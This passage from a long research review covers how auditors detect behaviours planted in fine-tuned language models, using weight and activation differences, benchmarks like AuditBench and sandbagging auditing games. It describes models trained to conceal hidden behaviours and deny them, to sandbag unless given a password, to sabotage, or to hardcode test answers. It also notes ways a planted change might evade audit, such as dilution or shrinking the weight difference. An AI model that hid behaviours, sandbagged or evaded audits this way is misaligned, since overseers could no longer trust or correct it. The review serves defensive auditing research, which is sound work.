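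Youssef and colleagues could also read the false fact from the weights. They trained part of each model to take an edited matrix and name the new answer, such as a city, without seeing any question about it. Accuracy was between 88% and nearly 100%, and above 85% for types of fact absent from the training. The training used 600 matrices edited with the same technique, so the method suits a defender who knows what kind of tampering to expect.

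An auditor who has the original model as well as the edited one can find the whole edit by subtracting one matrix from the other, and can remove it completely by restoring the original matrix. This repair works without a mechanistic explanation because the edit is confined to one matrix and the update made no other changes there.

Even so, a compact change in the weights can alter many parts of the computation. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) used a related technique that spreads an edit over a few layers. One edit made a small Gemma model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. The paper compared *attribution graphs*, which map the internal features that contributed to an answer, from before and after each of 500 such edits. On average, 94% of the features in the later graph counted as new. Discarding changes no larger than those on questions about unedited facts left 14%.

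The filtered lists contained some features with a real causal role. Across 24 edits, turning up the top listed features moved the unedited model towards the new answer by about 8 logits, compared with 5 for the same number of features chosen by overall influence. Choosing by overall influence worked better for suppressing the old answer. The dictionary of features came from the unedited model, and it described the edited model less faithfully on the questions that the edit affected. Friedman and Song knew from the start which fact had changed, whereas an auditor with an unfamiliar update would have to work out the fact from a similar list of features.

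### Rolling back the whole update or training again

When no single part can be tested or repaired, the auditor can still undo the whole change. Subtracting the full weight difference from the changed model restores the reference model exactly, so no changed part is left to compensate and keep producing the behaviour. The auditor needs a stored copy of the earlier weights and confidence that the earlier model was sound, but doesn't need to locate or explain the change.

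A full rollback also removes everything useful that the model learned from the update. In Liao and colleagues' chart experiment, it takes accuracy from 0.985 back to 0.136. In the insurer example, the model would become less polite and get the refund rules wrong again. If the update also fixed a safety problem, that problem returns. And if the contractor's examples went into an earlier round of training than anyone suspects, the rollback won't remove the recommendation.

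Rolling back also gets harder after further training. If the company has trained a third version on top of the second, subtracting the second version's update from the third produces an untested model. The unwanted change was present during the later training, so what the model learned then may depend on it. The safe option is to return to the first version and lose both rounds of training.

Reversing only part of a fine-tuning change can improve a model. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned five Llama models to answer factual questions from memory, then restored the weights that had changed most to their original values. Reversing up to 90% of the updates didn't make the answers worse, and in some cases improved them by more than 10%. Some of the training had apparently done harm, since models trained on 1,920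 examples scored up to 14% lower than models trained on 240.

An auditor could restore as many weights as possible to their original values while keeping the refund rules working. This would leave a smaller difference to investigate, but Ye and colleagues measured only factual answers. A planted behaviour might survive a 90% rollback as well as the useful ones do, so the auditor would have to test for it separately.

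The company's other option is to return to the reference model and repeat the fine-tuning without the contractor's examples. This keeps the politeness and the refund rules, but it takes a full round of training and produces a new model that needs its own audit. It also depends on finding the bad examples. Knowing that the difference is about insurance helps with this far more than knowing that it is in layers 14 to 17, because someone can search the training data for insurance.

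If a company couldn't find the examples, it probably couldn't fix the problem by using the location instead and repeating the training with layers 14 to 17 frozen. Sehanobish and Lovering's results suggest that the remaining layers could learn the recommendation too.

Keeping the changed model and training it a little more on good examples takes less work. This worked well for OpenAI's misaligned models, but Glass and colleagues' results suggest a risk. Further training changed their models' behaviour but left the earlier edit to the weights almost intact. Corrective training might likewise leave a planted change in the weights while something else suppresses it. The model would then pass every test about moving house, but the recommendation might return if a customer later fine-tuned the model on its own data.

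## Whether access to internals helps auditors find hidden behaviour

The earlier repairs assume that the auditor already knows about the insurer. In a real alignment audit, they would start with a model that seems fine and wouldn't know what to ask it about. People who value located differences or readable features expect *white-box* tools, which read or alter a model's internals, to help find hidden behaviours, while those who prefer to compare behaviour doubt that such tools add much to good prompts. For a long time neither side had much evidence, because researchers had only a handful of models with known hidden behaviours to practise on.

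### A benchmark of 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models built for the purpose. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

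The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. In the milder version, the model imitates answers from which a language model has removed the confession. The stronger version, called KTO, also uses the original confessions as examples to avoid. Among the models that Sheshadri and colleagues first released, those trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests before the training against confessing and about 2% after the stronger version.

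The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is auditing, and in most experiments it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeds if another language model judges one of them correct. The agent ran 16 times for each combination of model and tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its audits. (An earlier account gives about 37%. The researchers later found a bug in the KTO training data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments.)

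Three black-box tools change how the agent samples text from the model. Prefilling supplies the opening of the model's answer, user sampling makes the model write the user's message, and text completion drops the chat format so that the model continues a piece of text. None did better than chat when the agent operated them itself. With *scaffolding*, a second language model writes up to 100 varied inputs for the tool and returns all the results at once. This raised success to 58.0% for text completion, 53.2% for user sampling and 51.6% for prefilling.

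There were five white-box tools:

- Two kinds of steering, one towards honesty and one towards confessing.
- A list of active features from a sparse autoencoder.
- The logit lens, which reads off the model's provisional predictions at a middle layer.
- An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe activations in words.

Their value depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model under audit.

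| Behaviour planted through | Training against confession | White-box tools on average, compared with chat alone | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9%, up from 40.2% | 86.6% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Within a point (34.4% and 33.5%) | Modest gain |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower | Gain of at most 2.1 points |

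The averages in the top row slightly understate how well most white-box tools did, because honesty steering scored 11 points below chat alone on these models. The other four tools must have averaged about 51%, which is a useful gain but still far below 86.6%. Text completion suits these models particularly well, because a model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 tends to write more of them when it continues a text.

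The bottom row is more worrying. On models that learned from demonstrations and then went through the stronger training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and no tool of either kind helped much. If a company's model resembles these, AuditBench gives little reason to expect that any of the tools would find its hidden behaviour.

Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the results also don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. Even when an audit succeeds, nine of the guesses on the agent's list can be wrong.

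### Evidence that the agent didn't use

One of the 14 behaviours is scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expresses when someone discusses specific legislation. In the version that had learned from documents and had the milder training, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with sparse autoencoder features. The features mentioned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and they led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became obvious. The activation oracle led to 14 successes on the same model. But scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, which don't use internals, led to 15 each, so the agent didn't need internals to find the behaviour.

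Another model writes code that passes a set of tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The autoencoder's output included a clearly relevant feature, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agents that saw it asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never checked for hardcoded answers.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*, meaning that a tool can produce good evidence without making the agent that uses it more successful. To measure evidence quality separately, they ran each tool outside an investigation and had a language model judge its output. In one version of this test, the judge already knows the behaviour and decides whether the output points to it. An auditor has to work out the behaviour from the output, which is much harder.

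They found three reasons for the gap, and each also affects black-box tools. First, agents underuse tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Second, noisy tools distract agents. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and agents then investigated those faults. In another experiment, agents that read summaries of the model's earlier conversations with Petri, an automated testing tool, asked the model about a third as many questions of their own as agents with chat alone. Third, agents misread good evidence. The Petri summaries for one model described quite directly how its enthusiasm grew over a conversation, but the agents reported sycophancy.

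In the insurer example, a list of active features that includes "home insurance" would be good evidence. To use it, an auditor would have to pick that feature out from others about refunds and politeness, guess that the model might be advertising, and think of situations in which it would advertise.

Some of the black-box tools' advantage may also come from better prompts. The autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle read the model's activations on 50 generic prompts that the agent couldn't change. The scaffolded black-box tools wrote new inputs for each call and could follow a hint from the agent. For example, an agent that suspected something about AI policy could request 100 text completions on that topic, but it couldn't request the features that were active when the model discussed it. Sheshadri and colleagues say that the scaffold matters as much as the underlying method,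 and that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

*Pando* (2026) avoids part of this problem. Its models make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, following a rule that exists only in their weights, and an agent must predict new decisions. An agent with a white-box tool gets the tool's output on the same queries, so any advantage has to come from the internals. Whether internals help can still depend on the test models. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the Pando models by a different method, and the logit lens improved most on those that regained the most general ability.

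*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a newer tool meant to close the gap by giving the auditor a complete hypothesis. The tool is a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe in plain language what it learned in training. With this tool, the AuditBench agent did better than with any earlier white-box or black-box method. The auditor needs access to the model's weights but doesn't have to locate or explain the changes that fine-tuning made to them.

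However, introspection adapters can produce false reports. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026), they missed some planted behaviours completely and consistently reported others that weren't there. The paper's alternative adapter detected all seven behaviours tested and roughly halved the rate of invented ones. It also uses the model's training data, which an auditor could search for insurers directly, although the planted behaviour in some of these models had spread beyond what the data would suggest.

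### One model or two

None of the white-box tools in AuditBench compares two models. The autoencoder lists the features active in PRISM-4, including any that are equally active in the original Llama, and the steering directions come from contrasting prompts within a single model. So the benchmark provides only indirect evidence about located differences. It shows how hard it is to use internal evidence in an audit, but doesn't measure how much that evidence would improve if the auditor could compare the model with a reference model.

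Subtracting the features that the original Llama also uses might well reduce noise, since "AI regulation" would be easier to spot in a shorter list. But an agent that compares behaviour would also benefit from a second model, as Google DeepMind's agents did. A fair comparison would give both kinds of auditor the reference model, which AuditBench doesn't provide.

Sheshadri and colleagues did compare pairs of models, but to check for side effects of retraining. After correcting the KTO bug, they compared three retrained models with the original Llama, using one method based on outputs and another based on activations. The comparisons showed that the retrained models sometimes invented facts, such as an exact parameter count for PRISM-4, and wandered off topic. This wasn't an audit, because the researchers already knew what they had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite one direct result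 in favour of internals, from the study of readable traces in activation differences. In that study, an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that relied on prompts.

### Audits by people

Human auditors may be better than a small language model at turning evidence into a hypothesis, but experiments with them are hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned what a model is hiding can't search for it again. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment, which used a model with a hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the objective. Researchers at Anthropic have since rebuilt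 the model and report that it withstands black-box red-teaming, which suggests that the successful teams needed more than ordinary conversations with it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that auditors lost, in which they had to decide which of five models prepared by another team were sandbagging, and on which tests. *Sandbagging* means hiding what a model can do during a test, so that it looks less dangerous than it is. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, performed worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but two had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as using too many double negatives.

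| Phase | Time | What the auditors could use | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 person-hours | Transcripts, prompts and probes of activations, but no training | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | 80 person-hours | Training on up to 16 worked examples as well | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the auditors relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. They concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release and accused all three harmless ones. Cedar had learned to imitate the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so its mistakes looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model. In a practice game with simpler models, the same black-box methods had caught one of two sandbaggers and flagged no harmless model.

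The auditors also had a white-box signal, and on Cedar it was correct. They had trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to detect when a model was pretending to be dishonest. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the auditors couldn't confirm that the probes were detecting deception, so they gave the scores little weight. They had some reason for caution, because double negatives set off the probes in a harmless model and the probe for Oak failed the auditors' own checks.

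This is probably the best example of the problem with an unexplained signal. The auditors would have done somewhat better by trusting the probes, which supports the view that such signals are useful as they stand. But they had no good way of knowing this at the time, and that is an argument for wanting interpretable features. Taylor and colleagues found afterwards that looking more closely at which tokens set off the probes could have raised the auditors' confidence, though probably not to the level of firm evidence.

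In the second phase, the auditors fine-tuned the models on a single correct answer to a test question. Cedar's scores rose sharply on many tests, and the auditors became 96% confident that it was sandbagging. Oak sandbagged only on a set of hacking challenges, and the auditors ran out of time to fine-tune it on those. They became less suspicious of Oak, although their earlier suspicion was correct. Later analysis showed that this training would have raised Oak's score on the challenges by about 35 percentage points. But it also raised a harmless model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

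The rules prevented the auditors from comparing the models with their originals or trying to identify those originals. Their only trusted reference was the small Llama 3.1 8B. With the originals, they could probably have caught Cedar without internals by comparing test scores, since the harmless models could not fall more than five points below their originals and Cedar was imitating a much weaker model. The originals would also have strengthened the white-box evidence. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that the probes scored Cedar higher than the Llama model it came from, and that an autoencoder feature about giving incorrect information became more active in Cedar during tests.

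The experiment used ten models across both games and one team of auditors, so it can't provide error rates. Sandbagging that was trained directly may also be harder to spot than sandbagging that a model has to arrive at by reasoning.

Audits go much better when a model hasn't been trained to conceal anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic's researchers had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide their behaviour, without flagging either of two harmless models. The researchers claim only that such an audit would catch overt sabotage.

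### Training a random part of the model

The single training example worked on Cedar because the skill was already there. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, apply a similar idea to unwanted behaviour. A model that already behaves badly in some hidden context should have less to learn when someone trains it to behave that way everywhere. The auditor therefore fine-tunes the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but lets the training change only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters. A language model scores how strongly the behaviour appears afterwards, and the auditor divides this by the score after training all of them:

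$$R = \frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training everything}}$$

Suppose full training produces a score of 80 in each of two models. If training only 5% of the parameters produces 60 in the first and 10 in the second, $R$ is 60/80 = 0.75 for the first and 10/80 = 0.125 for the second, and the auditor should look harder at the first. $R$ can't distinguish the models if the fraction of parameters trained is so small that neither learns anything, or so large that both learn the behaviour fully.

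Kane and colleagues studied five small models, each with a behaviour that appears only when the system prompt says that nobody reviews the answers. One of them, for example, stops warning users about obvious dangers. Ten standard attacks, such as writing the opening of a confession for the model to continue, couldn't distinguish these models from controls that always behave well. They then fine-tuned 5% of the parameters in each model and its control on 450 examples of the hidden behaviour, with no mention of reviews. All five models learned the behaviour faster than their controls.

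They also tested the method without controls, by training each of the five models on all five behaviours. Four of the models recovered nearly the full behaviour only when trained on examples of their own hidden behaviour. The method failed on the fifth, whose hidden behaviour is to stop partway through a task, because none of the models learned this behaviour well with so few parameters.

A more demanding test used seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. They had been trained on demonstrations and then given the stronger training against confession, a combination with which nearly every tool failed on the larger Llama models. The examples used in the test were related to the hidden behaviour rather than instances of it. For the model that is sceptical about AI legislation, they showed an assistant dismissing internal safety checks and calling for rapid deployment. Training 10% to 20%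 of an adapter's parameters separated all seven models from the original Qwen3-14B. But the researchers had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly, and they gave the method a rough description of what to look for. The AuditBench agent had to work without one, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, though it took a large search to find prompts that trigger this. The same search found no prompts that make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When the researchers trained 5% of an adapter's parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for both other behaviours.

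The AuditBench test compares how easily a changed model and its reference model learn something, so it bears directly on the value of an unexplained difference. The method needs access to the weights, or at least a fine-tuning service that allows partial training, but it doesn't locate the change. It picks the parameters at random, as Sehanobish and Lovering did in their comparisons, so it might work on a change too diffuse to locate.

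However, the auditor has to suspect the right kind of behaviour in advance. In the insurer example, they might write a few hundred answers in which an assistant promotes a company, then train both versions of the model on them. If the changed model learns to advertise much faster, the auditor has good reason to keep looking. If they suspect political bias instead and write examples of that, the test will probably show nothing. Kane and colleagues don't know how close the examples have to be to the hidden behaviour, and they haven't measured how often the method misses one or raises a false alarm. The method also doesn't reveal the trigger, so the auditor would still have to find out that the advertising starts when a customer mentions moving house.

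## Whether the signal survives when the change is diffuse

Kane and colleagues' test depends on an initial suspicion, which can come from comparing a changed model with its reference model. The comparison works remarkably well on models that have learned one narrow thing. In the insurer example, though, the training round that included the contractor's examples also covered politeness and refund rules, and most real updates cover far more than that.

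A change spread over many layers can still be easy to detect. Suppose fine-tuning makes each of 16 layers add a vector of length 0.1 to the residual stream. If all the vectors point the same way, they add up to a shift of length 1.6, which is easy to see even though each layer contributes only a small part. If they are perpendicular to one another, the total shift has length only 0.4, and no direction stands out. An auditor is therefore more likely to miss a change spread over many directions than one spread over many layers in the same direction.

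### A shift that appears on every text

The Activation Difference Lens, introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looks for a shift that is present whatever the model reads. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through both models and recorded the activation difference at the middle layer $\ell$ for each of the first five tokens. They then averaged over the texts, separately for each position $j$:

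$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \delta_{\ell,j}(x_n)$$

If fine-tuning adds 0.2 along a "cake" direction on every text, the average change along that direction is also 0.2. But if it adds 5 along an "insurer" direction on only one text in 10,000, the average change along that direction is 0.0005.

The researchers used the logit lens and a related method called Patchscope to turn the average into words. Patchscope gives the model a prompt that lists a few words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, and ends with a placeholder. The researchers insert the average difference at the placeholder, and the model's next token tends to name what the vector represents. They also steered the changed model by adding a multiple of the average to its activations while it answered everyday requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.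 When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about "cozy cat coffee".

The 33 model organisms had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty of them had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave bad advice, six played a game about a secret word, and one expressed a love of cats. At the best position for each model, between 20% and 80% of the top Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training. The researchers then gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and had another language model grade the agent's description of the training from 1 to 5. For false facts, a 2 meant the agent had found the subject, and higher grades required specific claims.

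| Evidence given to the agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results | None | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is the strongest evidence so far that auditors who use a model's internals can beat auditors who only prompt it when both have the reference model. But the lens shows only what the training was about, often just in outline. The agent usually learned that a model knew something odd about cakes, but not which false facts it believed. The average difference also doesn't explain how the model uses those facts.

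The trace also survived when it was combined with a much larger change. For five sets of false facts in two models, the researchers replaced the reference model with the version from before any chat training. The difference then included all of the chat training too, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. This is only limited reassurance, because the cake training came last and was only about cake. When the researchers looked at chat training alone, they found little or no readable trace. Models adapted to a broader professional domain had weaker traces that were still partly detectable.

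### Why dilution weakens the trace

The researchers think the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can predict the examples better by always being slightly prepared for cakes. To test this, they let $u$ be the average difference scaled to length 1, and replaced the part of the changed model's activation along $u$ with the reference model's:

$$h' = h^{\text{changed}} - \big((h^{\text{changed}} - h^{\text{reference}})\cdot u\big)\,u$$

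This made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It also made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting unrelated text, as one would expect if the shift was overfitting. It made the Gemma model slightly worse on unrelated text, but so did swapping along arbitrary directions, so that result is hard to interpret.

If the explanation is right, adding unrelated examples should weaken the trace, because a bias toward cakes hurts the model's performance on those examples. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Adding 4,000 samples weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With twice as much web text as fine-tuning documents, the effect of steering was close to the baseline in all three models tested. Some relevant tokens remained in Qwen at every ratio.

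The models also learned the false facts less well as the mixture became more diluted. The decline was largest in the small Llama model, which lost its trace after the first 4,000 samples. Part of the signal may therefore have been lost because there was less to find. The Qwen and Gemma models kept more of the false facts but still lost most of the trace.

These mixtures are also less diluted than a real update would be. Even in the most diluted one, a third of the training text was about the planted subject. A contractor who wanted to promote an insurer might need only a few hundred examples among hundreds of thousands.

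### Counting the tokens that rise

Diff Mining, Kocher and colleagues' method, searches for weaker traces in the output scores. It uses the logit difference $\Delta^v(x)$, which is the rise in token $v$'s score after text $x$ between the two models. A token's score can rise a lot without the token ever appearing in an answer. Suppose the insurer's name goes from a logit of −3 to −1 while the likeliest token stays at 12. The name is still only about two millionths as likely as the top token, so sampling would almost never produce it. But its rise of 2 may be among the largest in the vocabulary.

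At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method finds the set $S_{n,t}$ of the $K$ tokens whose logits rose most after the first $t$ tokens of text $n$. It then counts how often each token makes the list:

$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[v \in S_{n,t}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Kocher and colleagues recommend 1,000 texts, 30 positions in each and a $K$ of 100, which gives 30,000 lists. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token would appear in about 30 of these lists by chance alone. The auditor receives the tokens with the highest counts.

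Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on small Qwen models that had learned false facts about cakes. The training data ranged from cake text alone to two parts unrelated text for each part about cakes. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and an agent that saw them described the training better. However, the comparison used the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, and *Narrow Finetuning* had found that Patchscope gave stronger results. It also covered only one subject and one model size. The comparison shows that one method can miss a trace in diluted training that another detects, but the size of Diff Mining's advantage is uncertain.

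A harder test used a copy of the model with 52 hidden biases. The copy is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that had also learned to conceal the biases. Each bias is a false belief about what reward models score highly, for example that they give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense. One pass over web text produced lists of tokens, including some related to at least a third of the biases. "AI" was on about 60% of the lists, "Kotlin" (a programming language with its own bias) on 14.9% and "chocolate" on 12.5%. Ordinary words such as "with" were on about 7%, so the planted subjects stood out only moderately.

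That result should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers already had the list of biases when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who sees "chocolate" might well ask for recipes and notice something, but one who sees "aluminum", "iron" and "silicon" would have to guess that the model tends to give atomic numbers in parentheses, and "math" or "Tech" would hardly narrow the search. Still, the tokens would have given a useful start to teams that had spent tens of hours on the original game.

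The choice of text also matters. On multilingual text, the method surfaced words for colours, which belong to a bias about answers in Spanish. On school maths problems, it surfaced "odds", which belongs to a bias about how to write probabilities. In the insurer example, the auditor should probably run the method on customer messages. Even then, the count does not reflect how far a token rises, so a name that jumps only when someone mentions moving house would score low unless enough of the messages mentioned it.

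When a model has learned several things, Kocher and colleagues can also sort the tokens into groups that tend to rise in the same contexts. They put the logit differences into a large table $M$, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and approximate it as a product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

$$M \approx W H$$

Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens, and $W$ gives the strength of each group in each context. For a model that had learned false facts about cakes and comments in computer code, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the invented training documents. In this third group, the method had correctly detected an effect of the training, but the effect came from the documents' style rather than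 their message.

Broader training can also produce misleading leads. As the researchers mixed in more web text, pornographic words often became more prominent, probably because the original chat training had suppressed them. In a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". These words fairly summarize what such training does, but if the training had also planted a preference for an insurer, they could have kept signs of that preference off the list.

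### Keeping only the strongest direction

SVD rank truncation, one of two methods in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, relies on a change being concentrated in the weights. Truncation keeps only the strongest piece of each matrix's singular value decomposition, adds these pieces to the reference model, and throws the rest away:

$$\Delta W \;\rightarrow\; \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{T}$$

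The idea came from the *stable rank* of the matrices, which gauges how many directions matter:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A matrix with singular values of 10 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.01, and one with four equal singular values has a stable rank of 4. *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, a post that describes the method more fully, found that most matrices in an AuditBench adapter trained on documents had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The post speculates that the strongest component holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training not to confess it. If so, truncating the adapter to its strongest component would leave a model that still has the hidden behaviour but no longer conceals it.

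Each truncated model answered 15 questions about its own quirks, and GPT-5 made ten guesses from the answers. One model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. With its full adapter, it gave the bland answer that it sometimes hedges too much. With the truncated adapter, it said that it might be too agreeable towards people with certain professional affiliations.

The guesses included the hidden behaviour in 85% to 98% of cases for models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% for models trained on demonstrations. The result for document-trained models is impressive, although AuditBench's scaffolded text completion had already reached 83% to 87% on such models without a reference model or access to weights. This comparison is rough, because AuditBench's agent ran its own investigation, while GPT-5 only read the 15 answers. The result for demonstration-trained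 models is roughly what an agent can achieve by chatting with the model.

One explanation for the gap is that demonstrations produce a less concentrated change. Adapters trained on demonstrations do tend to have higher stable ranks, so the behaviour and its concealment may share the same pieces. The researchers also suggest that demonstrations don't teach a model to describe itself. Before the training against confession, models trained on text about their behaviour confessed 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for models trained on demonstrations. So even if the concealment were perfectly undone, most of the second group still wouldn't confess. Testing whether the truncated models still behave oddly, without asking them to confess, would help separate the two explanations.

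The model with 52 biases gives better evidence that spread matters. Its stable ranks are much higher, and keeping one piece per matrix revealed none of the biases. Keeping two pieces revealed three biases. Keeping three pieces also revealed three, and GPT-5 worked out that the behaviours related to reward models. The researchers call this test brief and preliminary, and GPT-5 could name at most ten biases. They also warn that all the AuditBench models use low-rank adapters, whose updates differ in structure from those of full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning might produce no dominant piece worth keeping.

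A low stable rank also doesn't indicate how many matrices are involved. Truncation keeps part of every matrix in the adapter, so it can isolate a behaviour that is spread through the whole network, as long as each matrix has one dominant direction. It can be applied without knowing which layers matter, but it doesn't identify them.

The second method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* is adversarial decoding, which amplifies logit differences. According to the abstract, it matched truncation on AuditBench. It also worked when a reference prompted to be safe replaced the original model. If a method that uses only output scores does as well as one that uses the weights, truncation's success is weak evidence that knowing the location of a difference is valuable.

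### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

Whether these methods would work as well on a real update depends on how closely model organisms resemble one. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training the same behaviours into models in many ways. Its 61 models have about a billion parameters each and state false facts about cakes, favour Italian food, or bring up submarines whenever the subject is military. Some were trained on documents or demonstrations, and others with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

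In the most realistic version, the researchers repeated the DPO stage of the OLMo model's published training with some of the data altered, so the model learned the quirk alongside everything else that stage teaches. They also made 96 *distilled* models by training a clean model of a different design on answers written by a model that already had the quirk. They adjusted the training so that models within each family showed the quirk about equally often. This meant that a model was not harder to read simply because it had learned the quirk less well.

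The table shows how often a language model that didn't know the quirk could identify it from an activation oracle's descriptions, on prompts unrelated to the quirk.

| How the model got its quirk | Quirk identified, on average |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| DPO within the original training stage | 10.8% |
| All distilled models | 16.3% |
| Distilled from models trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
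| Distilled from models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from models trained by DPO | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual model organisms are easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A distilled model is not trained on that data, only on another model's ordinary answers with the quirk in them. Their explanation fits the capital letters that Diff Mining picked up. It also means that an auditing method could score well on a benchmark by detecting the style of invented documents, a style that a contractor's planted conversations might not have.

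Their dilution results are less clear than the earlier ones. With equal amounts of related and unrelated data, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. The logit lens tended to find less in the diluted models, but many of its scores were too close to noise to use. Because these models showed their quirks equally often, the result supports the suspicion that some of the earlier loss came from weaker learning. Adding unrelated data apparently doesn't reliably imitate a diffuse update.

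When the researchers rewrote the submarine data with a language model, models trained on the rewritten data behaved the same but were generally harder to read. The ranking of training methods also changed between quirks and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so these differences aren't just luck, although the researchers checked only the cake models. The oracle and the logit lens worked better with the reference model than without it wherever the results rose above noise, which is some direct evidence for comparing two models over inspecting one.

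This evidence all comes from very small models with harmless quirks, and the integrated version changes only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours learned in earlier stages to be even harder to detect, but they haven't tested this.

Narrow training doesn't always leave a readable trace either. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues taught versions of Llama 3.1 8B three medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. They scored each model with the Activation Difference Lens, where a score of 1 means the quirk is no more readable than in the original model. When the training data included nothing unrelated, the models averaged at least 0.989 for every training method. The models had learned only to pick an answer to a multiple-choice question, and their training also included similar cases without the trigger, so being primed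 for the subject at all times would probably have made little difference to their performance in training.

Mixing in chat data therefore had nothing to fix, and it made the models' written reasoning less like the original's in all six comparisons. The researchers advise against it unless there is another reason for it. They prefer to shrink the whole weight difference by a factor $q$:

$$W = W_{\text{reference}} + q\,\Delta W$$

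In one model with an age bias, setting $q$ to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before. Shrinking the difference this way does not change its directions or stable rank, but it could make a planted change harder to detect with a screen based on size.

Relevant text sometimes revealed these biases, though unrelated text revealed almost nothing about them. Wang and colleagues read tokens from inside the models as the models answered medical questions, and in one model with the race bias, words such as "minimal" appeared beside the word "Asian". On the race bias, an auditing agent did better with any of the three internal tools than without them. On the age bias, steering the model towards honesty made the agent's results worse. The agent had a large advantage in every case because the researchers gave it ten biased answers to start with. An auditor looking for the insurer would first have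 to find the conversations about moving house.

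## What an unexplained difference can support in a safety case

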